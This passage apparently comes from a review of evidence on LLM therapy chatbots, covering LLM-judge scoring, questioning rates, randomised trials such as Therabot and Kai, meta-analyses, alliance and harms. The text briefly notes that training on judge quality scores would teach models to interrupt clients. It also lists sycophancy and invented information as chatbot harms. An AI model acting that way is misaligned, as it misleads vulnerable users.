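LLM judges penalised the brief replies heavily. On a quality scale with a maximum of 2.25, GPT-5.4's ordinary Chinese replies, which averaged 132 characters, scored 2.23, while its brief ones scored 0.41 and the human counsellors' replies scored 0.46. The same two judge models rated the long replies far more likely to interrupt the client, at 3.62 out of 5 compared with 0.10 for the brief ones. The judges could evidently recognise the problem when asked about it, but the quality criteria reward comprehensiveness,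 so training a model on that quality score would teach it to interrupt clients.

A chatbot shouldn't necessarily give minimal responses such as "uh-huh" to every fifth message. Human counsellors use them much less in text, probably because someone who has sent a message is waiting for an answer, unlike someone in mid-sentence. There is also no evidence here that minimal responses improve outcomes. Empathic reflections seemed just as obviously useful, but they had almost no correlation with benefit.

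Minimal responses also complicate Baldo and colleagues' comparison. Their human sessions were spoken, and their classifier labels a lone "okay" as shared understanding. Each such turn lowers the share of turns that contain a question. If a fifth of the therapists' turns were minimal, as in AnnoMI, leaving them out would raise the therapists' share from 27% to about 34%. The models would still ask more, but in the sessions the models led, the gap would shrink from 19 percentage points to about 12.

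### Do models ask too much or too little?

These studies seem to contradict each other. Coders and clinicians found too few questions in the 2024 chatbots and too little exploration in the newer ones, while Baldo and colleagues found too many questions. *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Bedi, Bucur and colleagues, March 2026) contains both results. In this study, GPT-4o-mini and four small open models wrote the therapist's next remark in 17 role-played CBT sessions led by licensed professionals. GPT-4o scored the remarks on six CTRS items, and the researchers also applied EPITOME's three measures of empathy. The table gives the results for models that worked without retrieved CBT guidelines, since adding the guidelines mostly lowered the CTRS scores.

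| | EPITOME exploration (0 to 2) | Guided discovery (0 to 6) | Focus on key thoughts (0 to 6) | Strategy for change (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 0.91 | 3.41 | 3.53 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.94 | 3.06 | 2.47 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.92 | 2.71 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.53 | 2.47 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 3.88 | 3.06 | 2.71 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.41 | 3.88 | 2.71 | 2.35 |

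GPT-4o-mini scored twice as high as the therapists on exploratory questions but lower than them on guided discovery. Mistral and Qwen scored lowest on exploratory questions but beat the therapists on guided discovery. Every model scored below the therapists on focus and strategy. The models are old and small, and another language model did the CTRS scoring, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, they suggest that asking many questions is not the same as exploring well.

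The conflicting findings on how many questions models ask have several possible explanations, and differences in prompts are the best supported. When Chiu and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask more about clients' experiences, its question rate rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. Their other figures imply a rate of roughly 44% for human therapists, so the new instructions moved GPT-4 from asking less than therapists to asking more. Llama 2 70B, however, stayed at about 47%. Length limits probably matter too. A chatbot with no limit has room for sympathy, explanation and several suggestions, while one restricted to two sentences must leave most of that out and often asks a question instead.

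The therapists used for comparison also differ between studies. GPT-4's original questioning rate of 29.9% was lower than that of Chiu and colleagues' therapists but slightly higher than that of Baldo and colleagues' therapists, who asked questions in 27.4% of their turns. The studies' categories don't match exactly, and the therapies differ. Chiu and colleagues' therapists practised motivational interviewing, whereas a CBT therapist also spends time on teaching and exercises. There may be no single correct rate of questioning, and more questions aren't always better. Qi cites research linking frequent questions to clients finding sessions less smooth and counsellors less empathic.

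Newer models may ask more questions than older ones, but the studies changed the models and the prompts together, so the effects of each can't be separated. Model age also can't explain why the 2026 results disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked far more questions than therapists in Baldo and colleagues' study, but the experts on ruptures criticised it and two other models for assuming feelings instead of asking about them. The task clearly differed, and the reasoning settings may have too. Models tend to ask for more detail in the middle of an ordinary session, but tend to produce a repair when told to repair a rupture.

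A difference in how models and therapists use a client's answers would reconcile most of the remaining findings. Suppose a model asks the man with the missed alarm what happened next, then how he felt, then what went through his mind. A rater could reasonably give credit for each question. He answers that he felt useless, as usual. If the model now asks what he did in the afternoon, it has asked four questions and explored very little. A therapist would be more likely to notice "as usual", ask when else he has felt that way, and help him find what those occasions have in common. Scoring by the number of questions would give the two conversations about the same score.

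Several findings fit this explanation. The Aarhus chatbot had trouble with key beliefs and guided discovery, models scored low for focus in Bedi and colleagues' study, and models tended to ask for more detail when a human therapist would have started an exercise. In MindVoyager, the models that varied their techniques most did not uncover the most. The explanation is still an inference, because none of these counts records whether a question built on the client's last answer or whether the therapist used the reply. Researchers could test it by coding each question together with the turns before and after it, in sessions where the same models meet the same clients with and without a two-sentence limit.

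## Trials that measure patients' symptoms

Measuring whether an LLM therapist helps people recover requires a trial with patients. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a chatbot or a comparison group and give both groups the same symptom questionnaires before and after. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike at the start, so a later difference is probably due to the treatment. Researchers usually report the difference as Cohen's *d* or the very similar Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

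### Therabot

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College fine-tuned on therapy dialogues. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial.

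The 210 participants were American adults whose screening questionnaires showed significant depression, significant generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. A screening questionnaire doesn't amount to a diagnosis, although Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), calls the participants "diagnosed". For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 waited for access, and the researchers measured symptoms at four and eight weeks. Users sent 260 messages on average, according to The Mental Elf, and individual totals ranged from 1 to 1,557.

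The table shows the average change in symptom scores, where a minus sign means improvement. Each row uses a different questionnaire, so scores can't be compared across rows.

| Participants | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waitlist, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waitlist, 8 weeks | Reported *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Generalised anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
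| High risk of an eating disorder | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 | 0.63 to 0.82 |

All the differences were statistically significant, and they are good results, though medium-sized. Dividing the difference in average change by the standard deviation of the changes gives an effect size of about 0.58 for depression at four weeks, and between 0.45 and 0.62 across the table. Most of the values in the last column would count as large, but Heinz and colleagues derived them from odds ratios rather than from the scores themselves.

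Staff also supervised Therabot by reading its messages after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate messages from Therabot, such as medical advice. The trial therefore didn't test how Therabot would perform if a company released it without these staff.

### Better than waiting

Xi's (2026) summary for clinicians, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gives the Therabot trial the highest evidence rating. Randomisation is a good reason for a high rating, but the trial compared Therabot only with a waiting list.

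People on a waitlist know they aren't getting the app. Those who have it expect to improve, get attention, and then rate their own symptoms, so some of their advantage could come from expectation. Some people on a waitlist may also put off seeking other help because they expect treatment soon, which would make the comparison group do worse. Comparing the app with a waitlist also can't show whether the conversation helped more than a workbook, a scripted chatbot or a daily reminder to reflect would have.

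A waitlist group shows how much people improve without treatment. Dartmouth reported that symptoms fell by 51% on average among depressed Therabot users, but this compares the users only with their own earlier symptoms. By eight weeks, depressed people on the waitlist had improved by 4.22 points, more than half of the Therabot group's 7.93.

A Swedish trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, illustrates the problem even better. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomised 102 adults with social anxiety to a waitlist or to four weeks of either CBT or psychodynamic therapy from the model. (Psychodynamic therapy looks for feelings and relationship patterns that the client is unaware of.) The chatbot consisted of several copies of Claude, including one that planned the treatment and one that checked each reply against the treatment protocol.

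Social anxiety fell by *d* = 0.79 in the psychodynamic group, 0.72 in the CBT group and 0.54 in the waitlist group. At the end of treatment, neither therapy was significantly better than waiting (*p* = 0.20 for psychodynamic therapy and 0.73 for CBT), and the two therapies did not differ significantly from each other. Both would have looked successful if there had been no waitlist group for comparison.

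A month later, the psychodynamic group scored 7.9 points lower than the waitlist on a 68-point scale, a significant difference. The CBT group's 6.2-point advantage was not significant. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the benefit may grow with time. However, the psychodynamic group had started 2.3 points lower, so it improved by only about 5.6 points more than the waitlist. The methods section also limits comparisons with the waitlist to the end of treatment, so the later result is best treated as exploratory. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since 46 of the 68 people with a chatbot completed the main questionnaire at the end of treatment, compared with 29 of the 34 on the waitlist.

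With about 34 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only moderate to large effects, so the chatbot may have had a smaller benefit. The trial still shows how misleading improvement can be without a comparison group. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* had a similar result with Wysa, a chatbot that predates LLM therapists. Among 76 patients waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service, average depression scores changed by 2.6 points both with Wysa and without it. Thirty patients dropped out. Benchmarks that report improvement in simulated clients usually lack a comparison group.

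### Kai against group therapy

The largest comparison with human therapists so far took place in Israel from April to October 2025. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomised 995 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. Kai combines exercises from CBT and other therapies with open conversation. The Jerusalem Post reported that the researchers collaborated with the Kai.ai platform.

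The same team published a second paper, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026). It describes 977 students, the same three groups and the same 12-week treatment. The paper almost certainly reports the same trial, so it shouldn't count as a replication. It gives the averages before and after treatment.

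| Measure | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |
| Depression (0 to 27) | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |
| Trauma symptoms | 4.25 → 3.51 | 4.39 → 3.81 | 4.57 → 4.04 |
| Well-being (0 to 100, higher is better) | 54.9 → 61.4 | 52.4 → 53.1 | 53.0 → 50.4 |

Kai users finished with significantly less anxiety than both other groups. But the table doesn't show that AI beats human therapy, because the group therapy had no measurable benefit for anxiety. Anxiety in the therapy groups rose by 1.2 points, exactly as much as on the waitlist. Group therapy did help with depression, but Kai's 0.65-point advantage on that measure didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance. None of the students received individual therapy, which is what most LLM therapists imitate.

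Kai users' anxiety fell by less than one point. More than half of Kai's advantage over the waitlist group came from the waitlist group getting worse. The trial period included Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, which may partly explain the worsening. Help available at any hour could be especially useful during a war, but the result may not apply to calmer places.

Kai's advantage looks larger in some of the other figures. Among students who began above the usual cut-off for clinical anxiety, 57% of Kai users were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waitlist. The advantage in anxiety remained three months after treatment, although about 35% of students had dropped out by then. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* points out that the students reported all the outcomes themselves.

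Satisfaction ratings poorly reflected these results. In the therapy groups, 91% said the sessions were helpful and 88% said they had learned new coping strategies, though their average anxiety had gone up. There was no sign in the waitlist comparison that their anxiety would have been worse without the sessions. Real clients can be this satisfied with a treatment that doesn't reduce their anxiety, so a simulated client's rating of a session as helpful is weak evidence of clinical benefit.

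### No benefit for new mothers

A longer trial found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which was published in *JAMA Network Open* and included 400 people from racial or ethnic minority groups in the United States who were pregnant or had a young baby. Half got a generative chatbot for maternal health and half a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher for anxiety (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower for depression (−1.05 to 0.59). The groups also didn't differ significantly in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups or sleep.

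These intervals make an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely on either scale. However, the chatbot covered maternal health in general, and participants didn't need to be distressed to join, so those with few symptoms had little room to improve. The trial is better evidence against giving such a chatbot to every new parent than against using an LLM therapist for depression.

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a more favourable result over six months, from a trial of 1,964 women in Mexico with mild to severe distress. Access to an AI-powered mental health app improved the women's mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm. Women with access also slept better and missed less work. The trial's size and practical outcomes make the result hard to dismiss, although an app can contain much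 more than conversation with an LLM therapist.

### The pooled results

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that pooled 20 randomised trials of generative systems. Depression improved slightly more with a chatbot than without one (*g* = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.41 to −0.02). With an effect of that size, the average chatbot user would be less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group. The difference in anxiety was not significant (*g* = −0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.02).

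Even the result for depression is uncertain. A more cautious calculation, which better accounts for how much the trials' true effects might differ, gave an interval from −0.46 to 0.04, a range that includes zero (no effect). Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. Few trials followed people for longer than three months.

The pooled estimate for depression is less than half of Therabot's effect, even using the smaller figures calculated from the scores. Therabot's participants started with significant symptoms, and staff supervised the chatbot, so Therabot may have had a better chance of showing a benefit than an app for mildly distressed students.

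Generative systems have also not clearly improved on older chatbots. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people, which found effects of −0.26 for depression and −0.19 for anxiety that had largely disappeared three months later. Most of those trials probably used scripted programs, because language models capable of open-ended counselling were then so new. Their results can be compared only roughly with those of generative systems, since the trials had different participants and control groups.

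Other reviews, which don't separate generative systems from older ones, report mixed results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of −0.40 for depression in ten studies and almost zero for anxiety in eight. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found benefits of about 0.4 for both conditions in students when the comparison group got little or nothing. Two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable extra benefit, but the interval for depression was wide (−0.58 to 0.91), so they could easily have missed a real one.

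### Alliance with a chatbot

People readily report a good relationship with a chatbot. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients in an outpatient psychotherapy sample had rated theirs with human therapists. In the Swedish trial, the average alliance rating was about 22 out of 30 after one week with Claude and about 25 after four weeks.

These high ratings don't separate effective chatbots from ineffective ones. The Swedish users reported a strong alliance even though they had not improved significantly more than the waitlist group. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* notes that Woebot, Wysa and Tess, which had all published results by 2018, also reported alliance scores comparable to human therapists' scores. In the meta-analysis that Yesil describes, generative chatbots had no advantage in alliance over other conversational programs, although users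 found them more empathic than rule-based ones.

A more useful test is whether users who report a better alliance recover more. Among 38 chatbot users, Hlynsson and colleagues found a moderate association between better alliance and greater recovery (*d* = 0.60), but it wasn't significant (*p* = 0.09). With so few people, the study could reliably detect only effects at least twice that size. The alliance ratings also came from the last week of treatment, so earlier improvement could have raised them.

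The Kai trial had far more users. Shoshani and colleagues asked them about Kai's warmth, empathy and professionalism, then modelled how their answers related to use and to symptoms. The abstract in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* appears to give a very strong association of −0.58 between alliance and symptoms. But ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) breaks the model into steps. Alliance was associated with engagement at 0.31, and engagement with symptom change at −0.58, so the indirect link between alliance and symptoms was

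0.31 × (−0.58) = −0.18.

This account fits the numbers, and it makes the link quite modest, not far from what researchers find in human therapy.

The model is based on the assumption that a good alliance makes people use Kai more and that using it more makes them better. But the trial randomised whether students were assigned to Kai or another group, not how much they used Kai. In the second paper, students who sent about 149 more messages (one standard deviation) had anxiety scores roughly 1.7 points lower after treatment, adjusting for their starting scores. Students who felt that Kai was helping may have kept writing to it for that reason. Lonelier students also wrote more and improved more.

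In the maternal trial, heavier use was associated with higher anxiety. Perhaps anxious parents used the chatbot more, or perhaps its answers gave parents more to worry about. The opposite results in these two trials are a good reason not to treat the amount of use as evidence of benefit.

### From transcripts to recovery

Users' own ratings aren't benchmark scores, so these results don't establish predictive validity. That would take scored transcripts linked to users' later symptoms.

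A study by the British company Limbic comes close. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) added a "cognitive layer" to a language model, a program that reasons about the conversation and guides the model's replies. In a randomised, double-blind comparison, Limbic's system scored higher on the CTRS than licensed CBT therapists, and 43% higher than any general-purpose model without the layer. The therapy took place in text (The Hemingway Report, *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery*), a format that may not show therapists at their best.

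According to the newsletter Therapist Brief, the researchers also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users of Limbic's product and found that stronger activation of the cognitive layer was associated with greater improvement in symptoms. This links the system's behaviour in conversation to changes in real users' symptoms, on a scale that a trial of human therapists could not easily match.

The layer raises CTRS scores, and more activation of the layer goes with more improvement, but this doesn't show that higher CTRS scores predict improvement, because activation isn't a CTRS score. The layer could raise scores by setting clear agendas, for example, but help users by getting them to practise an exercise. The scores then wouldn't measure what helped. Users also weren't randomised to different amounts of activation. A motivated user who describes a specific thought may activate the layer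 more and also be more likely to recover. The lead authors work for Limbic, so a replication by an outside team would be particularly useful.

Existing trials could provide a more direct test. Therabot's staff read its conversations, so clinicians or an LLM judge could score the early ones for guided discovery and compare those scores with later symptoms. The Swedish trial can't be used this way because it encrypted the conversations on participants' devices. This protected their privacy but prevented the researchers from even counting the messages.

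Such an analysis needs a fairly large number of users. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, the number required is about

*n* = (2.8 / artanh *r*)² + 3.

If transcript scores predicted outcomes as well as early alliance does in human therapy (a correlation of 0.22), 160 users would be enough to detect the relationship. If the correlation were 0.10, it would take about 780. Therabot's 106 users are too few in either case, but Limbic's 8,920 are more than enough.

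Even a clear correlation among users of one chatbot wouldn't show that a benchmark ranks different chatbots correctly. A cooperative client tends to produce a better-looking transcript with any therapist, so the score would partly measure the client. The better experiment is to assign users at random to models with different benchmark scores. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two models, each group needs about

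*n* = 2 × (2.8 / *d*)²

people. A difference of 0.2, about as large as the pooled difference in depression between a chatbot and no chatbot, takes 392 people per group. Two good models probably differ by less, and a difference of 0.1 takes 1,568 per group. That is a lot for a university trial but not for a company with thousands of users, which could compare two versions of its product this way before releasing the new one.

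### Where the 16% comes from

Articles about the lack of trials often claim that only 16% of LLM chatbots have undergone clinical testing. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) notes that the figure appears at the start of an April 2026 preprint, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. The preprint states that 16% of LLM-based chatbot interventions have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy, and cites a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues.

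Hua and colleagues reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots published from 2020 to 2024. They sorted the studies into technical tests, pilot studies of whether people would use the chatbot, and tests of whether symptoms improved. Among the studies of LLM chatbots, 16% tested whether symptoms improved, and 77% were still at an early stage of validation.

The 16% is therefore a share of studies, not of chatbots or products. One chatbot can be the subject of ten studies, and many products have none. A study counts toward the 16% if researchers measured clinical efficacy, even if they measured it poorly or found none. The figure fairly described research up to 2024, but it predates every trial of a generative chatbot described above, including Therabot's. By late 2026, the quality of trials was a bigger problem than their number.

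### Harms

Much less is known about harm. SmarterArticles describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues, who found 119 papers on the mental health harms of LLM chatbots in five databases and listed 22 kinds of harm. They consider the conceptual work on these harms speculative. They also conclude that it is unclear how often invented information, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

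Trials have done little to fill this gap. Yesil found minimal safety reporting in the 20 pooled trials. The Swedish trial is an exception because it included questions about unwanted effects. Of the 45 chatbot users who answered, 31 (69%) reported at least one effect that they thought the treatment had probably caused. The most common were the return of unpleasant memories (47%) and an increase in unpleasant feelings (29%).

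These effects aren't necessarily signs of bad therapy, since discussing a difficult subject can bring up painful memories. They might also have occurred without the chatbot, and the researchers reported no comparable figures for the waitlist group. To tell useful distress from harm, researchers would need to follow the same people for longer and see whether those who felt worse at first recovered.

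Rare, serious harm is harder to study. ReachMD reports no serious adverse events in the Kai trial, in which 336 students used the chatbot. When none of *n* people has an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. For Kai, that is about 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 people among a million users. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders and had licensed clinicians review messages that software had flagged as a possible risk. The rate could be higher in a product that is open to anyone and has no clinicians reviewing messages.
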